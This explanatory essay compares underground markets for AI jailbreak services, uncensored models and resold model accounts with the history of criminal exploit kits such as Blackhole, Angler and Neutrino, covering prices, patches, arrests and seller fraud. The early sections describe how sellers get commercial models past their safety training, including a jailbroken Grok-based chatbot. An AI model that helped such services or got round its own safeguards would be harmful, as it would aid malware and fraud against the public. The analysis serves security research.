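# Markets for AI jailbreaks compared with the markets for criminal exploit kits

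## What exploit kits and jailbreak services sell

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make that software do what an attacker wants. An exploit kit is a package of exploits on a web server that automatically attacks the browser of anyone who visits. Kits date back at least to MPack in 2006, and they let criminals who could not write exploits buy or rent them. A similar trade has grown around artificial intelligence since 2023. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse to help with malware or fraud, and sellers on forums, messaging channels and ordinary websites offer ways around the refusals. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets this help from a model despite its safety training or filters. A jailbreak service is a paid product that gives customers a commercial model with the limits already bypassed.

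Exploit kits and jailbreak services are both forms of crimeware-as-a-service, in which sellers rent criminal tools, with hosting, updates and support, to people who could not build them. A legitimate company can damage either product by fixing the weakness it relies on. But fixes are distributed very differently in the two markets, and much of what is sold as "unrestricted AI" contains no jailbreak to fix.

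### How a drive-by infection works

Exploit kits work by drive-by download, meaning that opening a web page is enough to infect the machine. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed this five-step process from about 77,000 malicious web addresses that Google had flagged.

1. A person visits a page that attackers control, usually an ordinary site that they have hacked. Attackers once used mysql.com, then among the thousand most visited sites in the world, in this way.
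2. The page redirects the browser through a chain of intermediate addresses, which hides the final one. In 99.8% of cases the exploit sat on a different domain from the page the visitor had opened.
3. The last page hosts the kit, which profiles the browser: it reads the operating system, the browser version and the plugins, such as Flash, Java or a PDF viewer.
4. The kit sends an exploit that matches this configuration. If the visitor has an unpatched version of the vulnerable software, the exploit takes control. Otherwise the attack fails.
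5. The machine downloads and runs a program that the kit's customer has chosen. It may steal passwords, send spam, show fake virus warnings or sell control of the machine to someone else.

Most attacks failed at the fourth step. Screenshots from the control panel of Blackhole, the leading kit of the time, suggested that it infected 9% to 14% of its visitors.

Several people share the work and the money, though one person can fill more than one role. The exploit author finds or adapts the code and keeps the package up to date. The kit operator runs the server. The traffic seller supplies visitors, and the customer supplies the malware and tries to profit from the infected machines. Under the older business model, a customer paid once for the software and ran it himself. A single-domain licence for the Phoenix kit cost $400 in November 2009 and at least $2,200 by 2012. Blackhole's author instead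 rented out ready-made servers by the hour or the month and took care of domain names and new exploits, so the same business was both author and operator.

Traffic had its own prices. A service named SellMeYourTraffic paid website owners between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visits and sent the visitors to Blackhole servers. Traffbiz, a Russian competitor, paid $1.60 per thousand visits from Russia and showed visitors from elsewhere a harmless banner. Such services also sold finished infections, so customers only had to supply a program and pay for each installation. Customers were ultimately buying a flow of infected machines. When a patch stopped one of the exploits from working, a renter could leave the repair to the author.

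### Four products under one label

The AI trade has no standard product. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), an overview by the security company Rapid7, lists packs of prompts, "wrappers" around commercial services, installations of downloadable models, stolen accounts and hijacked API keys (the credentials programs use to access a model). These products fall into four groups according to what a fix can do about them.

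The simplest jailbreak product is a prompt that the buyer pastes into a chatbot using his own account. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of 212 malicious AI services from 2023, recovered 182 jailbreak prompts that worked against commercial models. Forum members also give prompts away, which limits what sellers can charge.

The next product is a hosted service that runs on a jailbroken commercial model. The seller sets up a website or chat window that sends each customer's question, along with a jailbreak, to another company's model. A current example is Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that promises "no filters, no guardrails". *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, 2026) describes research that found Kriminal was using jailbroken access to Grok, xAI's model. Kriminal operates on the open web, with five public price tiers and a cryptocurrency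 checkout. This kind of service is the closest equivalent to a rented exploit server, because the customer never handles the jailbreak and the seller can replace it when it stops working.

Other sellers use an uncensored model instead of a jailbreak. Such a model was never trained to refuse requests, or somebody has removed its refusals. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Luciferus is an uncensored service sold by subscription on a hacking forum, according to *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026), which describes research by the security company Sophos. It competes with free alternatives. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found skilled forum users sharing instructions for self-hosted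 tools. One of them posted a script for a program called DarkGPT, with directions for running it on any of several downloadable models.

The last product is a stolen or resold account with a legitimate provider. Google's threat researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site iFeng relayed in *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). The top subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude can cost $200 a month. Some sellers guarantee free replacement credentials if the provider bans the account. These accounts are cheap and anonymous, but the model still refuses the same requests that it would refuse from an honest subscriber.

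A seller's advertising does not reliably show which of these products the customer will get. *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes a "hacker AI" whose source code had leaked. Analysts from the security company Positive Technologies and from ITMO University found that it contained an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with a standing instruction to act as an AI without restrictions.

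### Who installs the fix

After a software maker writes a patch for a flaw, the patch has to reach every machine that runs the program. For a browser plugin of the early 2010s, that meant many millions of computers, whose owners updated at different times or not at all. Security researchers distinguish zero-day exploits, which use flaws that have no patch yet, from N-day exploits, which use flaws that are already public and normally patched. N-days remain useful to criminals because some machines remain unpatched. A kit with a dozen old exploits can still infect visitors who have missed even one of the corresponding updates.

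A hosted AI model runs on its provider's servers, so no users are left on an unpatched version. A change to the model's training, the filters around it or its standing instructions applies to every customer at once. A change that stops a known jailbreak from working is a model-level safety patch. Users do not have to install it and cannot decline it. For these reasons alone, one would expect a jailbreak to lose its value faster than a browser exploit.

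The patch is quick but limited in scope. It works directly against a prompt written for that company's model. It also disrupts a hosted service that runs on a jailbroken commercial model, but only until the seller finds another jailbreak or switches to another provider's model, which the patch does not cover.

An uncensored model is a file on somebody else's disk, so the provider cannot alter it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of discussions on cybercrime forums, found that users have turned to sharing jailbreaks for offline models because these stay "frozen in time". The same users complain that these models are slower, need expensive hardware and give worse answers. The Russian analysts whom Kommersant cited estimate that open models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months, so the disadvantage at any given level of ability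 may not last long.

A stolen account also survives a safety patch, because the provider has to ban the account or revoke its key to cut off access. A buyer who wants forbidden help still needs a working jailbreak, though, and a patch can disable that.

### Four questions for both trades

Exploit kits and jailbreak services are very different products, but their markets can be compared on price, how quickly a product loses value after a fix, how concentrated the sellers are, and what happens after a takedown.

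Price data come mostly from adverts, and the units vary. Sellers may charge for a kit by the month, for traffic by the thousand visits, and for a chatbot by the hundred messages. *Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018), a study of eight anonymous online marketplaces, had to correct for "holding prices". Sellers who run out of stock often leave the listing up and raise the price to an absurd level so that nobody orders, which makes any average that includes those prices misleading. For criminal AI, Rapid7 treats all prices as indicative only, since fraud, rebranding and takedowns keep changing them.

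Decay is the loss of value once a fix exists. Researchers can measure an exploit's decay by tracking its price, or the number of attacks that use it, after the patch. For a jailbreak, the natural measure is the number of days until the model starts refusing again. Hughes and colleagues saw forum sellers charging for abusive images that a badly guarded model would produce for anyone, and they suggest also tracking such prices over time as a sign of how well the safeguards work. Prices need careful interpretation, because patching can lower or raise them. A patch should lower the price of the bypass it disables, but if patching is good in general, working bypasses become scarce, and a service that can reliably supply them should be able to charge more.

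A market's concentration is the share its few largest sellers hold, and that share depends on what one counts. Grier and colleagues recognised each kit by the pattern of its web addresses, and attributed 29% of the malicious addresses in their data to Blackhole. This figure does not measure Blackhole's share of victims or income. Nearly half of the hacked domains also led straight to a malware file, with no sign of whether a kit had been involved. In the AI trade, one can count brands or back ends. Lin and colleagues identified only eight back-end models in their study, so a market with many sellers may still depend on a few models. Counting back ends is more useful for studying patches, because patches take effect there.

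A takedown is an action by police, courts or companies to arrest a seller or seize the servers, domains or accounts in use. Measuring its effect requires counts from before and after, and some estimate of displacement, the movement of customers to another seller or tool. A seizure by itself proves little, because the business can continue after individual domains are lost. Grier and colleagues found that domains hosting exploits stayed active for a median of 2.5 hours, yet the business continued. In their data, 43% of the hacked domains sent visitors to more than one exploit domain, which the researchers attributed partly to operators replacing domains they had lost. They also expected that if a whole kit disappeared, others could take its place.

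### Adverts are not sales

Most of this evidence starts with sellers' claims about themselves, and many of the sellers are lying. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio (2009) examined the chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers and phishing kits. Every account of these channels mentioned "rippers", who take the money and deliver nothing. Herley and Florêncio argued that the channels were a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which only the seller knows the quality of the goods.

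A simple model shows how badly such a market can fail. Suppose that quality *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that a seller will accept any price above *q*, and that a buyer would pay up to 1.5*q*. If buyers could see the quality, every item would sell. Because they cannot, they judge by the average. At a going price *p*, only sellers whose goods have quality below *p* will offer them, so the average quality is *p*/2. Such goods are worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. This is true at any price, so nobody buys anything.

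Underground markets still see some trade because criminals find partial remedies, such as dealing repeatedly with partners they trust. Herley and Florêncio think the serious business happens between such partners, while the open channels are left to novices and those who cheat them. They conclude that adding up asking prices is an unsound way to estimate a market's size. Their argument applies less to a kit author with long-standing renters, who will leave if infections stop, than to an anonymous seller of "hacker AI", who can change his brand next month.

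Marketplaces with escrow and buyer reviews provide more reliable sales figures. Van Wegberg and colleagues used reviews as a proxy for sales and counted over 564,000 transactions across some 44,000 listings. They estimated that goods and services for cybercrime brought in at least $15 million between 2011 and 2017, with modest volumes for many of the products that criminals sell to one another. They also warn that subscriptions are poorly suited to these marketplaces and may be sold elsewhere. Exploit kit rentals and AI chatbots are both typically sold by subscription, so the best sales data cover them poorly.

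Test purchases and leaks have so far been the best check on the AI trade. Lin and colleagues paid for access to WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, three of the best-known early names, and never received it. The leak that Kommersant reported showed that about 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had paid, so multiplying the user count by the subscription price would have overstated income some twenty times. The advertised port scanning and virus generation did not exist, and the service mostly paraphrased public articles on security.

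Forum discussions support the same conclusion. Hughes and colleagues drew on nearly 98,000 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added a sample that ran to July 2026. They found many adverts for criminal chatbots and many requests for free access, but no significant evidence of users describing success with them. In 2026 they also saw a rise in scams, generally by people pretending to resell access to Claude. The lack of success stories on forums is weaker evidence than a leaked customer list, because people with a profitable method have good reason to keep it quiet and professional groups may not discuss their work there at all.

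## Blackhole: the leading exploit kit and its author's arrest

Blackhole was the best-known exploit kit of the early 2010s. It first appeared in 2010, according to the cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs (Krebs on Security, 2013). Its author, Dmitry Fedotov, known as "Paunch", rented out the kit until Russian police arrested him in October 2013. The business had kept running for years despite constantly losing servers and domain names, but his arrest ended it.

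### From licences to rent

Buyers of older kits such as Phoenix paid once and ran the software themselves, while Blackhole's customers could rent a ready-made server. Grier and colleagues report rents from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month, and say they cannot explain why the range is so narrow. The $50 may actually have been the price for a day, because Krebs on Security listed hosting at $200 a week in January 2013, which would cover only four hours at $50 an hour. Customers with their own servers could license the software for $700 for three months or $1,500 for a year.

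Renting made it cheaper to start and gave Paunch control over which version his customers ran. Updates were free during a rental or licence, and the criminals kept their software far more up to date than their victims did. Nineteen days after the launch of Blackhole 2.0, researchers could no longer find a live server running the previous version.

Paunch had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month, according to figures Krebs took from Group-IB, a Russian security company that had helped the police. Russia's Interior Ministry estimated that he and his gang made over 70 million rubles in all, about $2.3 million. The two income figures roughly agree, because $50,000 a month adds up to $2.3 million in a little under four years. The customer count is harder to reconcile with them, because a thousand simultaneous renters at $500 would have paid $500,000 a month, ten times the reported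 income. Many of the thousand were probably past or occasional customers, and the $50,000 may be what Paunch kept after paying his partners and suppliers.

On these figures, Blackhole earned about 15% as much as the whole cybercrime trade on the eight marketplaces that Van Wegberg and colleagues studied, and in less time. Krebs considers even the ministry's estimate a misleading measure of Blackhole's importance. Most customers used the kit to spread Zeus and Citadel, programs that steal online banking passwords, and the money these customers stole does not appear in Paunch's accounts.

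### Cool, the $10,000 kit

In October 2012 researchers began to notice another kit, called Cool, in attacks that spread ransomware, which locks a computer until the owner pays. A French researcher known as Kafeine reported that Cool contained an exploit for a Windows flaw previously used by a worm named Duqu. About a week later the same exploit turned up in Blackhole. In November a Java exploit also appeared in Cool and then in Blackhole, and Kafeine guessed that both kits came from the same team. Paunch confirmed this to Krebs by instant message and said that Cool cost $10,000 a month. Krebs suspected that Paunch was joking until he saw members of a closed criminal forum discussing the same price.

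Paunch sold the same exploits at two prices. Cool's customers got them first, and once researchers had exposed an exploit, he passed it to Blackhole's customers, who paid a twentieth as much. Cool's customers paid the premium for early access to exploits for patched flaws as well as zero-days. Oracle had already patched the Java flaw when Kafeine described the exploit for it, but other criminals did not yet have working code.

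According to Kafeine, only two gangs were using Cool. If both paid the full price, Cool brought in $20,000 a month. The gangs could probably afford it. One was spreading the Reveton ransomware, and the security company Symantec, which had gained access to a ransomware gang's control panel, estimated that gang's income at close to $400,000 a month. Paunch used the business to finance new exploits. An associate announced a budget of $100,000 for unpublished browser flaws and later doubled it.

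### What Grier and colleagues counted

The best measurements of Blackhole date from the spring of 2012, when Grier and colleagues combined two collections of malware. Google supplied the 4,967 distinct programs installed by the 77,000 addresses it had flagged. The team collected another 5,341 by repeatedly visiting known Blackhole and Phoenix servers. The researchers ran samples from these and other sources in isolated virtual Windows machines, recorded their network traffic, system changes and a final screenshot, and grouped the programs that behaved alike. Analysts compared the large groups with published descriptions and identified 32 families of malware that spread through drive-by downloads, including password stealers, fake antivirus software and "droppers", which install further programs for paying customers.

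Every customer of a kit ran the same code, so the part of the web address after the domain name kept the same format, and the researchers could recognise the kit from it. They used only Google's data for the comparison, because their own collection came from Blackhole and Phoenix servers and would have inflated those kits' shares. Blackhole had 29%, more than twice the share of the next kit, Incognito.

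Blackhole accounts for about 57% of the hacked domains in the study's counts that did not lead straight to a malware file. It also installed the widest range of malware, which suggests it had many separate customers. By contrast, 92% of the domains that led to Incognito delivered the same program, the password stealer SpyEye.

### Why short-lived domains did not stop the business

Grier and colleagues calculated the 2.5-hour median lifetime of exploit domains from records of DNS lookups, the requests computers send to turn a domain name into a numerical address. About three quarters of the lookups came from one American internet provider, so some domains may have lasted longer elsewhere.

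But visitors reached these domains through hacked websites, which had been in place for a median of 44 days. When an exploit domain failed, the attackers could send visitors from the hacked websites to a new domain. Blackhole charged $20 for a change of domain, unless the customer had a more expensive licence that covered several.

Blocklists did not keep up with this turnover. Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns browsers about dangerous sites, had directly listed only 22% of the exploit domains, which tended to last longer than the others. A typical listed domain received visits for 17 hours before Google flagged it and for 11 hours afterwards. Google caught the rest through the hacked pages that led to them, and the researchers concluded that it was better to look for those pages.

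The servers behind the domains lasted somewhat longer. *Driving in the Cloud* (Nappa, Rafique and Caballero, 2013) tracked 488 exploit servers over 11 months. The study identified each server by its IP address, so a server still counted as alive after one of its domains failed. The median lifetime was 16 hours, but 10% lasted more than a week.

They then grouped servers that shared domains, malware files or other settings, assuming that the same people ran them. Two thirds of these operations had a single server and soon disappeared. The others used 6.2 servers on average, but only 1.2 on any one day, so they mostly kept replacements ready instead of running many machines at once. These operations lasted a median of 5.5 days, and some went on for months. A replacement was usually a copy of the old server on a rented virtual machine. These machines cost from $10 a month, and with daily billing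 an operator could lose less than a dollar when a hosting company shut one down.

Hosting companies were often slow to act on abuse reports. Nappa and colleagues sent 19 reports about servers they had been watching for at least a day, with a recording of an attack as evidence. They received seven replies and report that 61% went unanswered. The servers stayed online for an average of 4.3 days after a report, or 3.0 days where the provider replied and 5.1 where it did not. One provider disconnected its server immediately. Another told the researchers to contact its customer and wait five days, after which the customer refused to act unless the researchers revealed their real names.

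The reported servers were harder cases than usual, because most exploit servers went offline within a day. The study had no matching group of unreported servers, so it could not measure how much sooner the reports ended the attacks. But even an instant response would have done the operator little harm. Nappa and colleagues recommended prosecuting the organisations that ran the operations and the specialised services that supplied them.

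### The arrest

Police arrested Fedotov, known as Paunch, and about a dozen other people in October 2013. Krebs guessed that the gang had broken an old rule of Russian cybercrime by helping people who robbed Russians. The interior ministry's statement mentioned customers of Russian banks. In April 2016 a Moscow court convicted seven people and sentenced Fedotov to seven years in a penal colony (Krebs on Security, 2016). The others received between five and a half and eight years, according to Sophos's news site, Naked Security.

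The arrest disrupted Blackhole immediately. *Blackhole Exploit Services Shut Down After Reported Arrest of Creators* (Lemos, 2013) reported that the kit's update service shut down on 4 October and that a companion service, which disguised malware from antivirus software, became unreachable. Customers still had running copies of the kit but no longer received new exploits. Cisco Talos, a research group at the network equipment company Cisco, last saw large numbers of Blackhole attacks on 9 October. After that, attacks fell almost to zero, and the few that remained used older material.

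Some customers moved to other kits within days. A group that sent spam through the Cutwail botnet, a network of infected computers, switched its links from Blackhole to a kit called Magnitude, according to SecurityWeek's *Blackhole Exploit Kit Use Falls Off After Arrest*. Reveton's distributors switched from Cool to Whitehole, according to Malwarebytes' *Blackhole exploit kit author reportedly arrested, changes already noticeable*.

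The rest of the displacement is harder to trace. Talos saw attacks by the Sweet Orange kit rise by about 214% shortly after the arrest, but that kit had also disappeared by about 17 October. Detections of Neutrino, Styx and Nuclear stayed about the same. Some former customers may have stopped for a while out of fear, since forum users worried that the police now had Paunch's customer database. But one of his partners, the exploit buyer who called himself "J.P. Morgan", announced that he would build a new kit. He advertised a budget of $450,000 for browser flaws, which doesn't show how much he actually spent.

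### An 87% fall and a 4% share

Cisco (2014) reported that the number of exploit kits had fallen by 87% since the arrest, but Sophos's figures suggest that the arrest had a much smaller effect. Sophos (2013) said that Blackhole was already in decline before the police acted. It accounted for only 4% of the infections Sophos saw in August 2013, two months before the arrest, and 2% just after it. Other kits, including Neutrino, Glazunov and Sweet Orange, had already topped Sophos's rankings at different times.

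The Sophos and Cisco percentages measure different things. Sophos gave one kit's share of the infections its own products detected. If Blackhole caused 4% of infections, its disappearance could directly remove at most 4% of them. Cisco's figure covers every kit and compares two dates. In a separate article, Cisco referred to "deployed" and "active" kits, which suggests it was counting copies in use rather than brands or victims.

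Both figures could therefore be right. Suppose 100 copies of various kits are running, and 87 belong to small Blackhole customers who attract very little traffic. The arrest could shut down all 87 while the other 13 kept causing nearly all the infections. This example is extreme, and no published count shows that the market looked like it. Some of the fall may also have come from rival operators reducing their activity, or from a decline that would have happened anyway. Cisco's comparison cannot separate these causes.

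Security companies disagreed about how important Blackhole was before the arrest. F-Secure said it had dominated the company's exploit kit charts until then, while Cisco called Blackhole and Cool the most widely used kits. Each company saw the attacks that reached its own customers, so their rankings could easily differ. The 29% from 2012 and the 4% from 2013 cannot be compared to show a decline, because the first is a share of malicious addresses and the second is a share of infections.

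There is strong evidence that the arrest ended Blackhole as a maintained service, since several companies saw its attacks collapse within two weeks, but much weaker evidence that it reduced drive-by attacks overall. According to Cisco researchers quoted by Computerworld, no later kit became as common as Blackhole had been, although Angler soon surpassed it technically. The same researchers found that hits from exploit kits fell by 88% between May and November 2014. That drop began seven months after the arrest, so the arrest probably wasn't the main cause.

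### Old exploits in 2015

Blackhole returned briefly two years later. In November 2015, researchers at the security company Malwarebytes noticed Java and PDF exploits that they had not seen for a long time. Malwarebytes' *Blast from the Past* (2015) traced them to a server with publicly browsable folders that held files from Blackhole's leaked source code. The attackers were using the original exploits to deliver new malware that few antivirus programs recognised.

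By then, those exploits failed on most computers. Duncan (2015), in *Everything old is new again*, admitted that he had overlooked the campaign because his test machines were too up to date for the kit to infect. He eventually infected an old Windows machine with Internet Explorer 8 and an outdated version of Java 6, and concluded that the kit was "not much of a threat".

People who used the leaked code didn't have to rent the kit, but they still had to buy or attract visitors. Suppose a thousand visits cost $2. If the kit infects 10% of visitors, as Blackhole did in its best years, each infected machine costs two cents. If patches have reduced the rate to 0.1%, each one costs $2. Malwarebytes saw signs that somebody was working on new landing pages, which choose and launch an exploit, but better pages could do little to raise the infection rate without newer exploits.

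## Angler and Neutrino: how the exploit-kit trade shrank

No kit immediately took Blackhole's place. Cisco's *Exploit Kit Creators Vying for Market Leader Role* reported that Fiesta and Neutrino were more active by mid-2014, but that there was no clear leader. By the end of that year Angler, which had first appeared in late 2013, was the most popular kit. It vanished in June 2016, and two days later the seller of Neutrino doubled his price. The trade, which had recovered from the loss of Blackhole, never recovered from the loss of Angler.

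### Angler's share and its owners

Angler accounted for 82% of kit activity in spring 2015, according to Sophos figures quoted in SecurityWeek's *Did Angler Exploit Kit Die With Russian Lurk Arrests?*. Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* (2017) reported that Angler made up 57% of the kit attacks Trend Micro recorded in all of 2015. Britain's National Crime Agency put Angler's peak at 40%, according to The Record. These figures come from different sets of victims, but all make Angler the clear leader.

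Angler began as a private tool. Kaspersky Lab's *Angler by Lurk* (2016) traces it to Lurk, a gang that robbed Russian banks and companies and built the kit to spread its own malware. Lurk began renting it out in 2013. Kaspersky suggests the gang needed the money, because banks had made theft harder and it still had a large staff to pay.

Other investigators name different people. The National Crime Agency says the crime group of Zain Qaiser, whom a British court jailed for blackmail and fraud, "owned and operated" Angler. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice unsealed charges against Maksim Silnikau and two others over a scheme to spread Angler through online advertising. The department linked Silnikau to the nickname "J.P. Morgan", also used by the Blackhole partner who had promised to build a new kit. If the two are the same person, Angler's business grew partly out of Blackhole's. These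 accounts could all be partly true, since one group may have written the kit while others ran copies or supplied the traffic.

### How Talos arrived at $34 million

*Threat Spotlight* (Biasini, 2015), a Cisco Talos investigation, gives the best inside view of Angler. The hosting company Limestone Networks gave Talos copies of servers that Angler's operators had rented. Victims' browsers connected only to a proxy, which passed their requests to a hidden exploit server. A third machine checked that the proxies were working, collected their logs and then erased them. Shutting down a proxy therefore did no harm to the kit itself. The proxies also cost the operators very little because they paid with stolen credit cards, and one account bought 815 servers in a week.

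Talos recovered the log of a single proxy, which had been active for 13 hours and had served Angler pages to about 90,000 internet addresses. It estimated the operation's income as follows:

1. The proxy sent exploits to about 9,000 addresses in a day, the average life of an Angler server.
2. About 40% of those attacks succeeded, a rate taken from earlier Talos research, which gives 3,600 infected machines.
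3. About 62% of Angler infections delivered ransomware, or 2,232 machines.
4. If 2.9% of those victims paid an average of $300, the proxy earned about $19,400.
5. The monitoring machine had watched 147 proxies in a month. That makes $2.85 million a month, or $34 million a year.

Cisco reached its headline figure of $60 million by rounding the total down to $30 million and then doubling it because this operation was responsible for about half of the Angler activity that Talos saw.

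The result depends heavily on a few of these numbers. The payment rate came from other research on ransomware, and if only 1% of victims paid, the annual total would be about $12 million. But Talos found only ransomware coming from Angler's two largest hosts, one of which was Limestone. If all of this operation's infections were ransomware, the total would rise to $55 million. The data also came from July 2015, an unusually good month for Angler. Two unpatched Flash flaws had just leaked from Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company, and traffic peaked when Angler's developers added them.

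Talos's estimate of about $34 million a year measures the ransoms that Angler's users collected, not the rent that the kit's owners charged, so it is not comparable with Paunch's $50,000 a month. The NCA later gave the same figure for Angler's annual turnover, but the exact match suggests that it reused Talos's estimate.

The 40% success rate is also easy to misread because Talos counted only the people to whom Angler sent an exploit, whereas Blackhole's rate of 9% to 14% is a share of its visitors. Angler's 3,600 infections were 4% of the 90,000 addresses in the log.

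Limestone removed the operators' servers, and Cisco announced the disruption in October 2015, but it seems to have made little lasting difference. Trend Micro's figures imply about 3.8 million Angler attacks per quarter in 2015, and the company counted 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2016, even though Angler paused in January.

### The weeks around Angler's disappearance

The most detailed record of Angler's last days is *Is it the End of Angler ?* (2016), which Kafeine, the researcher who had tracked Cool, published on Malware don't need Coffee. Other sources cover the weeks before.

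- Around 30 April, Nuclear, another leading kit, disappeared. Talos and the security company Check Point had recently published research on it.
- On 11 May, researchers saw Neutrino delivering CryptXXX, a type of ransomware that they had previously seen only from Angler. Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016) dates a steep fall in Angler traffic to the middle of that month.
- On 1 June, Russia's security service, the FSB, announced the Lurk arrests. Police had detained about 50 people in 15 regions and jailed 18 of them pending the outcome of the case, according to Reuters' *Russia's FSB security service says arrests hackers who defrauded banks* (2016).
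- On 4 and 5 June, Kafeine noticed that a group using malicious adverts was sending its traffic to Neutrino.
- On 6 June, he found that a group he called GooNky was spreading CryptXXX through Neutrino. It had used only Angler for years, and had even taken its holidays when Angler did.
- On 7 June, at about 5:30 GMT, his tracker recorded its last Angler attack.
- On 9 June, Neutrino's seller raised the price of a dedicated server from $3,500 to $7,000 a month. He also stopped offering shared servers at $880 a week.

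The arrests very probably ended Angler. In a later article, Biasini reported that a single account had registered about 85% of the roughly 125 domains used to control Lurk's malware. The account also owned a domain that delivered malware for Angler. Kaspersky, which had helped the police, confirmed in August that the Lurk gang had created Angler.

But the arrests came too late to explain most of the decline in Proofpoint's data. The company reported in June that total kit traffic had fallen 96% since the beginning of April, and later reported that by May it was already down 94% from its January peak. Customers had also begun to leave Angler at least three weeks before the FSB's announcement. The operators may have been winding down the business, or they may have known that the police were close, but there isn't much evidence for either explanation.

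### What Neutrino's price rise means

Neutrino's seller could double his price because Angler and Nuclear had both disappeared and their customers had few good alternatives. The increase suggests that the market shrank because supply fell. If criminals had lost interest in exploit kits, he would have had to lower his price.

The size of the increase is less certain. Sophos reported a rise of only about 20%. Loeb (2016), on IBM's security site, repeated the figures of $3,500 and $7,000 from Kafeine's article. Check Point also put the new price at around $7,000, which it said was close to Nuclear's usual price, according to SC Media's *Neutrino rental price doubles as Nuclear and Angler disappear*. Neutrino may therefore have been a cheaper kit whose seller could now charge the going rate for a leading one.

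The end of weekly rentals affected small customers more than the doubling of the price did. The minimum price of Neutrino rose almost eightfold, from $880 to $7,000. A seller who doubles the price can lose half the customers and still bring in the same revenue, with fewer servers to run.

Displacement to Neutrino looks almost complete as a share of June's kit traffic, but very weak relative to April's volume. Proofpoint estimated that Neutrino attacks delivering CryptXXX made up as much as 75% of kit traffic in June. Total traffic that month was only 4% of April's, so those attacks equaled at most about 3% of April's traffic. Two major groups of attackers appeared to suspend their campaigns instead of moving fully to Neutrino.

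Neutrino's seller closed to the public after three months, even though high prices should have attracted new sellers or encouraged him to expand. On 9 September he wrote, "we are closed. no new rents, no extends more", as quoted in Softpedia's *Is Neutrino shutting down or going private?* (2016). He had been losing customers to a kit called Rig for about a month. Cisco and the domain company GoDaddy had also just shut down many of the advertising campaigns that sent traffic to Neutrino, according to Proofpoint's *Where have all exploit kits gone*.

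### From 27 million attacks to 65 sessions

Rig took over the market, which kept shrinking. Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* found that activity in early 2017 was still only about a tenth of its level a year earlier. The best numbers for the following year come from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its report *Rig EK One Year Later* counted web sessions that contained a marker of Rig's Flash exploit.

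| Source | What it counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro, in Dark Reading | Attacks by all kits | 2015 to 2016 | 27 million to 8.8 million (−67%) |
| Proofpoint | Activity of all kits | Early 2016 to early 2017 | About −90% |
| Unit 42 | Sessions with Rig | January 2017 to January 2018 | 812 to 65 (−92%) |

Rig still accounted for the vast majority of kit traffic in January 2018. If its decline was typical, the last two rows together imply that the trade had shrunk to about 1% of its early 2016 size. This figure is rough because it combines two companies' data.

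Much of Rig's decline came from losing two customers. Unit 42's *Decline in Rig Exploit Kit* reported that hits fell by about half when the pseudo-Darkleech campaign disappeared at the end of March 2017. They halved again in May, after the EITest campaign turned to tech support scams, which use fake virus warnings to get people to phone a number and pay. Rig had lost about three quarters of its traffic, though none of its sellers had been arrested.

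Rig's remaining customers had less lucrative uses for it. Of 39 published sightings of Rig from January 2017, 36 involved ransomware. A year later, Rig mostly delivered password stealers and programs that use the victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency. Prices also fell. In January 2019, the seller of a newer kit, Fallout, asked $1,300 a month, less than a fifth of Neutrino's price in June 2016.

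### Why no kit regained Angler's scale

By 2016, new kit authors were short of usable exploits. Arrests alone are a poor explanation for the lack of a successor, because criminals had a better kit within about a year after police arrested Blackhole's author.

The last patch for a flaw used by any major kit was issued on 12 May 2016, a year before Proofpoint's article. Anyone who had fully updated a computer during that year was safe from every commercial kit. N-days, flaws that already had patches, had once stayed useful for weeks or months. Faster patching, much of it through automatic updates, shortened that period just as new zero-days became rare. But the shortage of zero-days began after most of the fall in kit activity that Proofpoint recorded, so it better explains why the trade failed to recover than why it collapsed.

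Browsers also became harder to attack. A sandbox confines a program so that a successful exploit cannot easily reach the rest of the computer, and click-to-play stops Flash content from running until the user allows it. Both make even an unpatched flaw less useful to criminals. Users were also moving to Chrome, which the kits were largely ineffective against. By May 2017 Internet Explorer 11 and Edge together had only 19% of the desktop market, and having fewer users does not make a browser's exploits easier to write. These changes reduced the return on every new exploit, but they were too gradual to cause a 94% fall in a few months.

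Criminals could meanwhile reach victims without exploits, by persuading them to open an email attachment or install a fake update. The botnet Necurs, which sent huge volumes of malicious email, went silent at around the same time as Angler but returned after about three weeks. Biasini found that the account behind Lurk's domains had also registered some of Necurs's control domains. Necurs's operators may have escaped arrest, but they also had a business worth restarting, because email attacks did not need a steady supply of browser flaws.

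Ransomware gangs later relied increasingly on stolen passwords and on brokers who sold access to company networks. Most of that shift came after the kits collapsed, so it helps explain why demand never returned, but not why traffic fell in 2016.

The arrests therefore explain why Angler ended when it did. The loss of good exploits and easy targets is the best explanation for why nobody replaced it. The cause of the steep fall in spring 2016 remains unclear.

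### Fixing a flaw and removing a target

Talos's data from July 2015 show that Angler depended heavily on flaws in two programs. Almost 75% of the exploits it served attacked Flash, and a little over 20% used a single flaw in Internet Explorer. Angler had already stopped attacking Java, once a favourite target.

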